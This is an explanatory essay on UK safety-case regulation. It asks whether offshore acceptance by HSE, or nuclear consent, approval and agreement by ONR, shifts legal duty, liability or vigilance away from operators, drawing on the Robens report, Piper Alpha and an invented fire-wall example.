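# Does a regulator's acceptance of a safety case shift responsibility from the operator to the regulator?

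## What is a safety case, and what does responsibility for it mean?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular installation or system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company that runs the installation writes it, and a regulator examines it. The practice is oldest in Britain in the nuclear industry, where the regulator is now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Offshore oil and gas followed in the early 1990s, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) now examines those cases jointly with the Secretary of State.

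An offshore operator may not start up an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. HSE's guidance note *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* tells inspectors that acceptance is a matter of professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe", although most people would take it to mean that. Ministers have been just as firm that the operator is responsible for safety, both before and after acceptance. If that is right, it is not obvious what responsibility the regulator takes on by accepting the case, or whether the people running the platform still act as though they were fully responsible.

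### The document and its owner

The duty holder is the person or company legally required to control a risk. This is the operator of a production platform, the owner of a mobile drilling rig, or the company that holds the licence for a nuclear site.

The duty holder makes claims about safety and supports each one with an argument and evidence. For an offshore installation, one claim might be that the crew could survive a gas fire in a protected refuge until a rescue vessel arrived. The argument would be that the walls resist the heat for long enough and that smoke cannot get in. The evidence would be fire tests on the wall panels, leak tests on the ventilation dampers, and records of drills showing how long people take to reach the refuge. A full case repeats this for every hazard that could cause a major accident. It also covers how the company is managed, including who authorises maintenance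 and who oversees the people responsible for checks.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of the principles its inspectors apply, names the duty holder as the prime user of the safety case. Directors should be able to base decisions on it, and the people on the plant should be able to work to the limits it sets. ONR holds that the licensee's prime responsibility for nuclear safety lasts for the lifetime of the installation and cannot be delegated. The draft also warns that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, because someone has to carry out the commitments in it. The final version is due in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

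Some of a safety case's value comes before a regulator reads it. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, written while he was an Australian official working on offshore safety, argued that the main benefit comes from preparing the case. He described a 1970s platform that its owners had modified to take an extra pipeline. While preparing the safety case, the operator realised that long runs of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. But Wilkinson also knew of well-run installations with poor safety cases, and of poor installations whose cases made conditions look somewhat better than they were. A regulator may check the plant as well as the documents before accepting a case, and often does so at length for new installations. For other installations, much of that checking happens after acceptance.

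### Goals, prescriptions and the general duty

Safety cases belong to a style of regulation that lawyers call goal-setting, which they contrast with prescriptive regulation. Wilkinson illustrated the difference with two old British rules. Regulations from 1965 prohibited anyone from using a power press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. This rule is prescriptive because it specifies what must be done, when and by whom. The Factories Act 1961 required only that every dangerous part of machinery be "securely fenced", so the factory owner had to work out which parts were dangerous and what kind of fence would be adequate.

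Prescription can work. Many people credited the power press rules, together with active inspection, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubted that anyone had done the research to isolate the cause. The weakness of prescription is that somebody in government has to know the machine well enough to write the rule. This is easier for stamping presses, which are simple and number in the thousands, than for an offshore platform, which is close to unique and which its operator knows far better than any civil servant does.

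Most British goal-setting duties require the duty holder to do only what is "reasonably practicable". It must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers usually speak of risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means the same thing for an inspector's purposes. The greater the risk, the more a company can reasonably be expected to spend. A failure of that relief pipework would have had major consequences, so £6 million was not an excessive price for valves, but it would be for preventing a few bruises on a stairway. The standard calls for judgement, and two competent engineers can disagree about how much it requires. Companies welcome a regulator's agreement partly because it seems to settle how much is enough.

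The most important goal-setting duties are the general ones in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Every employer in Great Britain must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees, and must avoid exposing other people to risk. Nothing in that depends on whether an official has looked. A joiner with six staff and a circular saw has no licence and no safety case, and may never meet an inspector, yet owes the duty in full from the first day of business. Permissioning, meaning regulation in which an activity may not proceed until the regulator has agreed to it, is an extra layer for a few high-hazard industries. The operator of a platform with an accepted safety case owes the same general duties as the joiner, and owed them before it submitted anything. (How far an accepted case helps a company in court is a separate matter, of defences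 and the burden of proof.)

### Robens and the fear of relying on the state

The 1974 Act grew out of a committee of inquiry that the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, set up in May 1970 under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain and half a million were injured. The committee reported in 1972. Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, sent the full text of the report to a committee of the Queensland parliament as a precedent for dealing with wage theft.

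The Robens committee thought there was too much law. It counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. It believed this volume did psychological harm by teaching people to see safety as "a matter of detailed rules imposed by external agencies" and so leave it to the agencies. The committee called apathy the most important single reason for accidents at work. It put the primary responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them", and wanted the state to concentrate on influencing attitudes and setting a framework.

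The committee had some evidence that more rules would not help. Factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966 and recorded 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 involved a clear breach of a regulation. Most of the rest came down to habits of work, untidy sites and human error. This is decent evidence that rules miss most accidents, but not that rules make people careless. The committee based that second claim on its own impressions and those of its witnesses. Ashton (2022), in the fiftieth-anniversary study *Reflections on Robens*, drew on the historian Chris Sirrs to show where the idea may have come from. Six months into the inquiry, a review of the evidence already highlighted the factory inspectorate's belief that a mass of restrictive law might inhibit self-help by industry. The committee seems to have quickly dismissed the opposing view of the Trades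 Union Congress, which wanted more inspectors and bigger fines. The committee's use of the word "apathy" also caused offence, because some readers thought it blamed injured workers. Ashton considered that unfair and pointed out that the committee told employers to look to their own attitudes first.

The Robens committee's discussion of licensing bears directly on safety cases. Several witnesses had urged a large extension of licensing, and some wanted a licence for every works manager. The committee refused, partly because of the cost and bureaucracy, and partly because too much reliance on licensing "might tend to encourage" the notion that primary responsibility for control lay with the licensing authorities. Yet it recommended licensing for high-hazard installations, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals, because the state needed tight control there. The founders of the modern British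 system therefore recognised the danger and accepted it for the most hazardous plants. Their wording was cautious, and they gave no example of licensing having that effect.

### Piper Alpha

The offshore industry stayed largely outside this new scheme for the next sixteen years. Parliament had passed a separate offshore statute in 1971, and officials wrote detailed rules under it until 1980, ending with the regulations on well control. From 1977 the general duty in the 1974 Act also applied offshore, but the Department of Energy enforced both sets of law through the same division that issued licences to explore and produce. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, called the combination untidy at best and incoherent at worst.

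On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by the American company Occidental, and killed 167 men. The platform used a permit-to-work system, in which written permits were meant to show each shift which equipment was out of service. The system failed at a change of shift, and workers started equipment that was still under maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The first blast knocked out the fire-control systems. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the shared pipelines, which fed the fire, and Piper Alpha's manager did not try to lead an escape.

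Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, conducted the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He criticised Occidental for a superficial attitude to the risk of a major emergency, and found the department's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. Even so, he did not recommend giving the state a much larger part in running safety offshore. In a passage that Paterson quotes, he wrote that a regulator cannot be expected to take direct responsibility for managing safety from day to day, which "is and remains in the hands of the operator". He proposed that each operator submit a formal safety case to a stronger regulator, HSE, and that goal-setting regulations replace most of the prescriptive ones, which he thought had encouraged a mentality of mere compliance.

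In the same paragraph, Cullen agreed with a witness who had told him that safety could not be legislated. The reasoning does not depend on who offered it, though the witness was the head of Conoco's British company and may have had an interest in saying so. Wilkinson made the practical point that a regulator can never be on the platform all the time, and that only the operator knows it well enough to manage it. This is a good argument that the regulator could not do the operator's job, but it leaves open whether the operator will do that job as well once the regulator has accepted the safety case.

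The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. Presenting them to the Commons on 12 November 1990, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, said that primary responsibility for safety "has always been, and will always remain, with the operator" (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1990). Frank Dobson replied for Labour that the government was responsible too, and asked Wakeham to confirm that eight full-time field inspectors had been covering 217 installations at the time of the disaster. Wakeham replied with larger numbers, of inspectors in general and of officials working on safety. He returned to the principle in a debate the following March (Hansard, 1991). He said inspectors might sometimes have to take direct enforcement action, but that this would be the exception. They would ordinarily probe the operator's assessments, audit how it monitored itself, and test the results.

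### Three senses of responsibility

Wakeham and Dobson were partly talking past each other, because "responsibility" can mean at least three things: legal duty, liability and vigilance.

Legal duty is what the law requires someone to do, and Wakeham mostly had this in mind. Parliament can require a regulator to assess safety cases without reducing the operator's own duties. On this reading, Dobson could be right about the government and Wakeham right about Occidental.

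Liability concerns who is punished or pays after harm. It usually follows duty, but not automatically, because a prosecutor has to bring a case and a court has to convict. Occidental had already been to court and paid a fine once, after the permit-to-work system broke down and a man died on Piper Alpha in 1987.

Vigilance is about who actually keeps looking for danger. Cullen found that Occidental's senior managers "were too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained". The Robens committee had noticed something similar on a smaller scale. When the law required shipbuilding and construction firms to appoint a safety officer, other people in the firm sometimes behaved as though their own responsibilities had shrunk, even though their duties hadn't changed.

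Piper Alpha shows that an operator can have both the legal duty and the liability and still lack vigilance. In July 1988 Occidental had the legal duty over the system that was about to fail, and it had recently been held liable for an earlier failure of the same system. The platform had no safety case, so the disaster is not evidence about accepted ones. Government inspectors did visit regularly and found a number of faults, but the managers remained confident.

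Acceptance may therefore shift responsibility in one sense but not in another. Statutes and licence conditions show where the duty lies, and court records show who has been punished. Vigilance is much harder to observe, and it could weaken after a regulator accepts a safety case even if the duty and the liability have not moved.

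## What does acceptance of an offshore safety case mean in law?

Britain has had three sets of regulations on offshore safety cases, and all three have made acceptance a condition of operating. The first, made in 1992, carried out Lord Cullen's recommendations after Piper Alpha. The second replaced it in 2005. The third, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, implemented a European directive and replaced the second in "external waters", which are the territorial sea around Great Britain and the British part of the continental shelf. The 2005 regulations still apply in internal waters such as estuaries, according to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*.

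In internal waters the regulator is HSE alone. In external waters the law gives decisions about oil and gas to a "competent authority", meaning HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly. In practice this is the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR), a partnership between HSE and the Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning, which is part of the government's energy department. According to HSE, OMAR is not a legal entity, so each partner charges operators separately. Since 6 April 2026 the same regulations have also covered offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production (HSE, *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*), and HSE is the sole competent authority for those.

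### From design to decision

The operator of a new production platform must send the regulator a design notification early enough that it can still change the design if the regulator raises anything within three months. The regulator has to reply, even if only to state that it has no comments. The operator does not have to agree with the comments. HSE tells its inspectors, in guidance on the equivalent 2005 rule, that an operator who considers a concern but does not act on it may not have broken that rule, but the regulator may later be unable to accept the safety case.

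The safety case itself is due at least six months before operation starts. A production platform starts operation when drilling begins from it on a well that might release petroleum, or when petroleum first comes aboard, whichever is earlier. The owner of a mobile drilling rig must submit its safety case at least three months before moving the rig in British waters to work there. The regulator can agree to a shorter period for either.

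The 2015 regulations list 24 items that a production platform's case must contain. They range from the maximum number of people on board to the arrangements for a temporary refuge, and include a summary of how the workforce took part in preparing the case. Most of these are descriptions. The operator must also demonstrate that:

- its management system is adequate to ensure compliance with safety law, and it manages its contractors satisfactorily;
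- it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control them.

Duty holders now submit their cases through an online portal. OMAR's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025) has separate sections on "assessment issues", clarifications and the final decision. OMAR can also return a case to the duty holder. The regulations allow the regulator to request any further information it needs before it can accept a case. A fire specialist might ask, for example, how the operator calculated the time smoke would take to enter the refuge. The duty holder must supply the information and make any necessary changes.

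The regulator then accepts the case or declines to. The regulations do not provide for conditional acceptance, although an operator can include a plan of improvements in the case itself. Under HSE's circular *Delegated Authority* (2018), only certain senior managers who hold their posts permanently can accept a case on behalf of the competent authority. Someone standing in for one of them may approve a specialist's assessment report but may not accept the case.

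### What the regulator can do later

Acceptance has no expiry date. The operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary of the results, but need not resubmit the whole case for acceptance. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* describes the purpose of these reviews as giving duty holders, the workforce and the regulator some confidence that the case remains fundamentally sound. Between reviews, the operator must revise the case whenever appropriate. A revision that makes a material change, such as moving a platform to a new location, has no effect until the regulator has accepted it.

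The regulator can order a review of the safety case at any time. It can also direct the operator to revise the case on a particular matter, but it must explain why and allow at least 28 days. If it does not accept the revision, it may suspend the safety case, and the operator must keep the installation out of operation until the regulator lifts the suspension.

That sequence could take months, but the regulator can also act faster. If it considers the measures proposed in a safety case insufficient to meet the law's requirements, it can notify the duty holder, who must then stop operating or not start. Inspectors can also still serve improvement and prohibition notices under the 1974 Act.

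A duty holder can appeal if the regulator refuses to accept its case, directs it to revise the case or suspends the case. The appeal goes to the Secretary of State, who is also half of the competent authority for oil and gas and must appoint someone to decide it. Either side can insist on a hearing, which is held in private. The regulator's decision stands in the meantime, so an operator with a suspended case cannot resume production by appealing. The regulations give nobody a right to appeal against acceptance. A crew member who thinks the regulator has accepted a bad case can report the concern confidentially, and the operator must tell its workers how to do so.

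### The test for acceptance

The fullest published account of what the regulator is deciding is HSE's guidance note for offshore inspectors, SPC/ENF/158. This is the note in which HSE warned that acceptance does not mean the installation is safe. An acceptable case, according to HSE, contains the information that the regulations require, and so enables HSE to decide that it makes "a reasoned case for health and safety". HSE's legal adviser thought that it would be reasonable to accept a case on these criteria:

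- there is no prima facie evidence that the operator is breaking the law on major accident hazards, apart from trivial matters, or the case contains an improvement plan for each failure;
- the case contains all the factual information that the regulations require;
- the demonstrations that the regulations require are not deficient.

A demonstration is deficient if the management system is unlikely to ensure compliance, if the audit arrangements are unlikely to work, if weaknesses in the risk assessment are likely to invalidate the decisions based on it, or if further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable.

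HSE also tells inspectors that "demonstrate" means show rather than prove. Evidence that looks convincing should normally be enough, and inspectors should use professional judgement "rather than extensive scrutiny". HSE bases its decision on the information in the case and any clarifications and amendments made during the assessment, without verification.

Some of this is undemanding, since a regulator can accept the case for an installation that it knows does not comply with the law, provided that the operator has a plan to correct this. The last ground of deficiency is much more demanding, because the inspector has to consider whether the operator could reasonably do anything else to reduce the risk. An inspector who accepts the case is therefore agreeing that, on the facts supplied, the operator's measures appear to be enough.

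An inspector who accepts a safety case is not agreeing that the facts in it are correct, or that the operator will do as it has promised. If a safety case gives 30 seconds as the start time for the fire pumps, the assessor has to judge whether 30 seconds is fast enough. Accepting the case does not confirm that the pumps start in that time, and the legal adviser's criteria do not require anyone from HSE to time them. This is also why HSE treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious contravention, since HSE would have agreed to something that did not exist.

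HSE wrote SPC/ENF/158 for the 2005 regulations, but its test seems to have survived in external waters under the 2015 regulations. HSE has since published *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015), a guide for duty holders better known as L154. HSE also still lists the older assessment principles for offshore safety cases (APOSC) on a guidance page that covers both sets of regulations. The best evidence that the test survives is the wording of the law. The duty holder must still "demonstrate" matters that correspond closely to those in the note, and the regulator must still have "accepted" the case before operation begins. The main additions are environmental, including an estimate of how effective the response to an oil spill would be. Nothing in the 2015 regulations makes acceptance a certificate of safety or requires the regulator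 to verify the operator's facts before accepting the case.

### Why the law requires acceptance

Parliament could have required operators only to submit a safety case. The onshore chemical industry already worked in roughly that way. Its 1984 regulations, known as CIMAH, followed an explosion that killed 28 workers at a chemical plant at Flixborough and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. Under CIMAH, companies with major hazards sent reports to HSE but did not need HSE to accept them.

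When HSE consulted on the first offshore regulations in 1992, it received more than 100 responses. One objection from industry was that formal acceptance went further than the onshore rules. Tony Barrell, chief executive of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, replied later that year in a conference paper, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. He thought the objectors had misunderstood Cullen and underestimated the importance of acceptance.

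He first pointed out that Cullen had asked for acceptance. Two of Cullen's recommendations explicitly required the regulator to accept safety cases as well as receive them. This answered the claim about Cullen's intentions, though it did not show that Cullen was right. It also mattered politically because the government had promised to carry out every recommendation.

Barrell's second argument was about consistency. A CIMAH report only had to provide information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate. He thought it would be inconsistent for the authorities to demand a demonstration and then not decide whether to accept it. Consistency does require the regulator to reach a view, since a demonstration has to be made to someone, but it does not require the company to wait for that view before operating. The onshore regulations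 that later replaced CIMAH also required a demonstration, yet a plant's continued operation did not depend on the regulator accepting its report. A regulator that disagreed with the report could take enforcement action.

Barrell's third argument, about the workforce, best justifies taking that step offshore. People on a platform live next to the hazard, far from help, and a small fire can escalate before they can leave. Barrell thought acceptance would give them "an additional level of assurance" beyond what onshore workers had. An assessor who finds before production starts that the refuge is too small can keep the platform shut, but if the problem is found later, the crew are exposed until somebody enlarges the refuge. Barrell also explained that the submission periods were meant to allow discussion before the operator had made irrevocable decisions.

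The promise of assurance is hard to reconcile with HSE's later warning to inspectors. If acceptance does not mean that the installation is safe, it seems to assure workers that a competent outsider has read the operator's argument, has had the power to stop the platform from starting, and has found no good reason to use it. That is worth having, but it is less than many workers would take "assurance" to mean. Barrell did not think that acceptance moved responsibility away from operators, with whom he said it lay "first and foremost". Like Wilkinson, he thought much of the regime's value came from preparing the case.

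### Accepted or approved

Newspapers and companies often report that the regulator has "approved" a safety case. Lawyers and inspectors tend to correct this to "accepted". Does the distinction matter in law?

The choice of "accept" was probably deliberate, because the 2015 regulations use "approve" elsewhere. Operators who want to prepare a single safety case for several production installations need the regulator's written approval to do so, and the regulator must then decide separately whether to accept the case. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also allows regulations to ban an activity "except with the consent or approval of a specified authority". The 2015 regulations begin by listing the powers under which the minister made them, and this power is not among them. Its absence is weak evidence, because the minister also relied on a broad power to implement European law.

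Officials choose their words less carefully outside the legislation. HSE describes OMAR's role as "accepting, assessing, approving and/or inspecting" safety cases, oil pollution plans and various notifications, without specifying which verb applies to which document. In SPC/ENF/158, HSE compares granting an exemption with accepting a safety case and describes both as "giving permission".

The first effect of acceptance can fairly be called permission, since operating without an accepted safety case is an offence. In its enforcement guidance for the 2005 regulations, HSE starts from an improvement notice but tells inspectors to consider prosecution as well.

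The second change, which is less well known, adds to the operator's legal duties. An accepted safety case becomes the "current safety case", and the operator must ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in it that may affect health, safety or the environment. After acceptance, if the case requires two people to check a valve before maintenance and the operator routinely sends one, the operator is committing an offence, even if no other regulation mentions that valve. HSE advises inspectors to enforce this duty only for significant matters and not to pursue oversights that pose no serious risk.

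An operator that departs from the accepted case in an emergency has a defence if it can prove that following the procedure was not in the best interests of people's health and safety and that there was not enough time to revise the case. The law therefore allows for the possibility that an accepted procedure will turn out to be dangerous.

Acceptance does not change the operator's other duties. The general duties in the 1974 Act continue to apply, as do separate regulations on fire and explosion, the design of installations and wells, and how installations are managed. The 2015 regulations provide several defences, but the regulator's acceptance of the safety case is not one of them. They also require a company's policy on preventing major accidents to take account of the operator's "primary responsibility" for controlling the risks of such accidents.

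The distinction between accepting and approving a safety case is mostly one of wording. If Parliament replaced "accepted" with "approved" throughout the regulations and changed nothing else, the operator would need the same permission and owe the same duties. Those duties survive acceptance because no provision says that acceptance discharges them. The distinction would therefore help neither the company nor a prosecutor in court. The word "accepted" does serve as a reminder that the operator's duties continue, and it may affect how managers and crews understand the decision, since people who hear that an official has approved something tend to assume that the official has vouched for it.

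### An invented example: the fire wall

Suppose a gas platform has a crew of 80. Its safety case relies on a refuge separated from the gas compressors by a fire wall. The operator calculates that evacuating everyone might take an hour, and the case lists the wall's fire resistance as two hours. The regulator's fire specialist asks about smoke and the doors, gets sensible answers, and has no reason to doubt the two-hour figure. The regulator accepts the case and the platform starts up.

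Two years later, an engineer ordering replacement panels reads the original test certificate. The manufacturer had tested the wall against a pool of burning liquid. Nobody has lied and there has been no fire, but a leak from the compressors would more likely produce a high-pressure jet of burning gas, and the manufacturer's later tests show that the wall would last about 20 minutes against one.

The operator has been running the platform with an accepted safety case. No provision automatically cancels an acceptance because of a mistake in the case, which remains current unless the regulator suspends it. The operator may also have met its duty to follow the case, since the wall is the one the case describes and the crew may have followed every procedure.

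The operator has probably broken other duties, and may have been breaking them since production began. Its general duty to its employees under the 1974 Act applied throughout, and the fire and explosion regulations require it to protect people on the platform. A court would consider whether a stronger wall, or another measure such as a water spray, was reasonably practicable. It probably was, because 80 lives depended on the refuge. The operator may also have failed to prepare the safety case properly, although the law required it to address only what it could reasonably have been expected to address at the time. It would struggle to rely on that limit, because the certificate was in its own files.

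The operator must have a verification scheme, under which an independent checker confirms that safety-critical equipment such as the wall is suitable. If the checker missed the problem, the operator still has to answer for the scheme, because the safety case regulations place no duties on the checker. The operator would have a defence to a charge about the scheme if it could prove that the checker was at fault and that the operator itself had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The licensee, which holds the petroleum licence and appoints the operator, must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the operator carries out its duties. Whether the licensee had done so would depend on how closely it had been supervising the platform.

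Once the engineer reports the problem, the operator has to act without waiting for the regulator. Under the 2015 regulations, a duty holder whose activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident must reduce that risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and must suspend the activity if necessary. Running the compressors beside an inadequate wall would probably be such an activity. The operator might shut them down, or lower the gas pressure and take non-essential staff ashore. It must tell the regulator about these measures immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. If there were also signs of a gas leak, making a major accident an immediate risk, it would have to report that without delay too.

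The operator then has to correct the safety case. Replacing the wall would be a material change to the installation, so the operator must refer the change to the independent checker and send the regulator a revised case, normally three months before the revision takes effect, though the regulator can agree to a shorter period. Meanwhile, the procedure in the accepted case is still for the crew to gather behind the weak wall. If a fire broke out the next day and the platform's manager sent everyone to the far end of the platform instead, the operator could rely on the defence for departing from an accepted procedure when following it would be dangerous.

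The regulator could direct the operator to revise the case, or prohibit operation immediately if it thought the temporary measures were insufficient. Its officials have committed no offence by failing to notice the wrong test. Under the regulations, it would not be a crime even if the regulator had failed to carry out one of its own duties, such as replying to the design notification. An individual convicted on indictment of breaking the same regulations can go to prison for up to two years.

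## What do consent, approval and agreement mean at a nuclear site?

Nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Great Britain without a nuclear site licence from ONR. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 applies the same rule to fuel factories, stores of used fuel and several other kinds of plant. ONR grants each licence to a named company for a defined site, and the company cannot transfer it. A licence can last from construction until the final clean-up, which may be a century or more later.

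The Act also requires ONR to attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. According to ONR's guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), licences typically carry the same 36 conditions. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) gives their full text. They cover matters such as marking the site boundary, training, maintenance, radioactive waste and decommissioning. Most are goal-setting, and the usual wording is that the licensee "shall make and implement adequate arrangements" for the matter in question.

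None of the 36 conditions provides for ONR to accept a safety case. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and to send ONR any of the documents that ONR specifies. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for every operation that may affect safety, and Condition 15 requires arrangements for reviewing safety cases periodically. ONR can grant the licence before most of the safety case exists. The applicant has to show that the site is suitable and that the company can manage it safely, but the report that justifies construction only has to be ready before safety-related building work starts.

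An offshore operator therefore needs one main decision, on one document, before it can start up, while a nuclear licensee needs many smaller decisions over the life of the site. The legal effect of each of these smaller decisions depends on which power ONR uses.

### The six primary powers

ONR calls the powers written into the licence conditions its "primary powers". A licensee that fails to comply with one commits an offence.

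| Power | What ONR does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Names something the licensee must do, or a stage it may not pass without consent | Condition 29: the licensee must carry out extra tests and inspections "as ONR may, after consultation with the licensee, specify" |
| Approval | Endorses a document or arrangement, which the licensee then cannot change alone | Condition 14, on arrangements for safety cases: "once approved no alteration or amendment is made" without ONR's approval |
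| Consent | Permits a stated activity to start or continue | Condition 30: if ONR so specifies, plant that has shut down for maintenance may not start up again "without the consent of ONR" |
| Direction | Gives an order | Condition 31: the licensee must, "if so directed by ONR, shut down any plant, operation or process" |
| Agreement | Relaxes a requirement | Condition 30: "ONR may agree to an extension of a plant's operating period" |
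| Notification | Gives formal notice that triggers a duty | Condition 21: "if so notified by ONR", the licensee must submit the safety case for new plant and wait for consent before operating it |

ONR often combines these powers. It creates a hold point by specifying, notifying or directing that the licensee must not go past a certain stage. Under ONR's guidance for its inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), only consent can release such a hold point. ONR gives consent in a formal document called a licence instrument.

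The Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk, for example, shuts down periodically for inspection and maintenance, and needs the regulator's consent to restart. ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) found that competent people had done the work to the required standards, and that no outstanding issue prevented a restart. It recommended issuing licence instrument 564 to give consent.

Agreement, as a primary power, is a concession that appears in only three conditions. ONR can use it to suspend an approved operating rule temporarily, lengthen a maintenance interval or postpone a shutdown. ONR's *Agreement to extend the operating period* (2025) recommended letting a reactor at Torness in Scotland run from 25 July 2025 to 9 February 2026 before its next shutdown, because ONR had found no reason to refuse.

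In both cases ONR worded its conclusion as a lack of objections, which slightly understates what its inspectors do. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) requires them to judge whether the duty holder's assertion that it is safe to proceed is adequate. The licensee still makes the assertion, and ONR decides whether the licensee has supported it well enough, which is close to what HSE decides when it accepts an offshore safety case.

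### What approval adds

Approval affects the licensee's documents more than any of ONR's other powers. Under 23 of the 36 conditions, once ONR has approved an arrangement, the licensee may not alter it, even to improve it, unless ONR approves the alteration.

ONR usually decides whether to use this power. The licensee submits only the parts of its arrangements that ONR specifies, and controls the rest itself. The main exception is the nuclear safety committee, a group of experts that every licensee must set up to advise it. The licensee always needs ONR's approval for the committee's terms of reference. ONR approved them in May 2024 for Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset, and the licensee had to apply again when it later wanted to amend them (ONR, 2026). ONR used the equivalent power over decommissioning in its *Approval of Sellafield Ltd's arrangements for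 key decommissioning milestones under LC35(4)* (2026).

Suppose an operating rule requires two ventilation fans to run at all times, and the licensee's engineers discover that running both would spread a fire. If ONR has not approved the rule, the licensee can correct it through its own change procedure. If ONR has approved it, the licensee has to ask ONR to approve a new rule, or to agree to suspend the old one in the meantime. The licence conditions have no equivalent of the offshore defence for an operator that departs from an accepted procedure in an emergency.

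Approval therefore gives ONR a role in the document's content, because ONR has endorsed the wording and can veto every later version. Consent does not fix the wording in this way. After ONR consented to the restart of Sizewell B, the licensee could still revise the supporting safety case, although it would have to control the revision as a modification, and ONR could intervene if the change was serious.

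It is less clear whether ONR takes on some of the legal responsibility for arrangements it has approved. The licence conditions require the licensee to have adequate arrangements, and they make no exception for approved ones. If an approved procedure turned out to be inadequate, the licensee would probably be in breach, even though it could not have changed the procedure without ONR's approval. ONR might find it awkward to prosecute a licensee over wording it had endorsed, but the licence does not make that endorsement a defence.

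Condition 34 contains one narrow exception, where ONR's approval does change the licensee's duty. The condition requires the licensee to keep radioactive material and waste from leaking or escaping, so far as is reasonably practicable. It does not apply to discharges of radioactive waste that follow an approved operating rule or an environmental permit. If ONR has approved an operating rule, a discharge that follows it does not breach Condition 34, even if it otherwise might have. The other conditions and the general law still apply.

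### Powers that the licensee grants

"Agreement" also has a quite different use. A licensee can state in its own arrangements that certain activities will not start until ONR has agreed to them. ONR calls the control this gives it a "derived power". Derived powers can cover construction, commissioning, modifications, decommissioning and changes to the organisation.

ONR tells inspectors that the use of derived powers "has no statutory basis". These powers are administrative arrangements that the licensee sets up to comply with its licence. If the licensee ignored one, ONR would consider using its primary powers or taking other enforcement action. But the licensee might already have broken the law, because Condition 22 requires it to implement its arrangements for modifications as well as make them. Starting work without an agreement that its own procedure required would arguably breach that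 condition, so the difference in legal force between derived and primary powers may be smaller than "no statutory basis" suggests.

ONR finds primary powers inflexible and often unnecessary. With derived powers, it can match the amount of control to the hazard, and the licensee can update the arrangements after consulting ONR. ONR also believes derived powers encourage effective self-regulation. This is plausible, because a licensee that helps choose its own hold points may treat them as part of managing safety, but ONR offers no evidence for it.

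Another reason ONR gives is that it can use derived powers before there is any radiation hazard. Pouring concrete releases no radiation, but it can commit the licensee to a poor layout. A licensee that has built a wall in the wrong place can argue that moving it would now cost grossly more than the extra safety is worth, although drawing it in the right place would have cost almost nothing. A hold point before construction lets ONR raise the problem while it is cheap to fix. This is a good argument for early hold points but only a weak one for derived powers, because Condition 19 already allows ONR to require consent for stages of construction.

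EDF, which runs Britain's operating nuclear power stations, has used this system for safety cases on ageing reactors, whose cores are made of graphite bricks that lose weight and can crack over time. EDF sent ONR a case for continuing to run the reactors at Heysham 2 and Torness after a certain type of cracking had begun. ONR then notified EDF, under EDF's own arrangements, that it must not proceed without ONR's agreement. For Hartlepool and Heysham 1, an inspector recommended agreement to a case that raised a limit on graphite weight loss to 50%, and ONR described this as "Agreement to safety case NP/SC 7789". This is about as close as the nuclear system comes to accepting a safety case, but the case concerned one limit, not the whole power station.

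ONR does not always issue a licence instrument for less significant work. It can release a hold point by email or in the minutes of a meeting. It can also take a submission "for information only", in which case the licensee may go ahead under its own arrangements. ONR describes this as permission by implication.

### One modification, step by step

In April 2026 ONR inspected Sellafield, a large nuclear site in Cumbria, before deciding whether to permit a modification there. Sellafield Ltd wanted to retrieve packages of special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium, from one store, put them in outer packaging and move them to another store. The work could not start until ONR agreed to release hold point 623. Condition 22, on modifications, contains no primary power of agreement, so ONR appears to have been using a power derived from Sellafield Ltd's own arrangements.

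**The safety justification.** A licensee first classifies the proposed change by its importance for safety. ONR's guide for inspectors, *LC22* (updated April 2026), outlines four categories. A proposal might belong in the highest if a mistake could give someone off the site a radiation dose of more than 5 millisieverts, roughly what a person in Britain receives from natural sources in two years. For this classification, the licensee should normally assume that no safety systems work, because otherwise a dangerous job with good safeguards would look minor and escape scrutiny.

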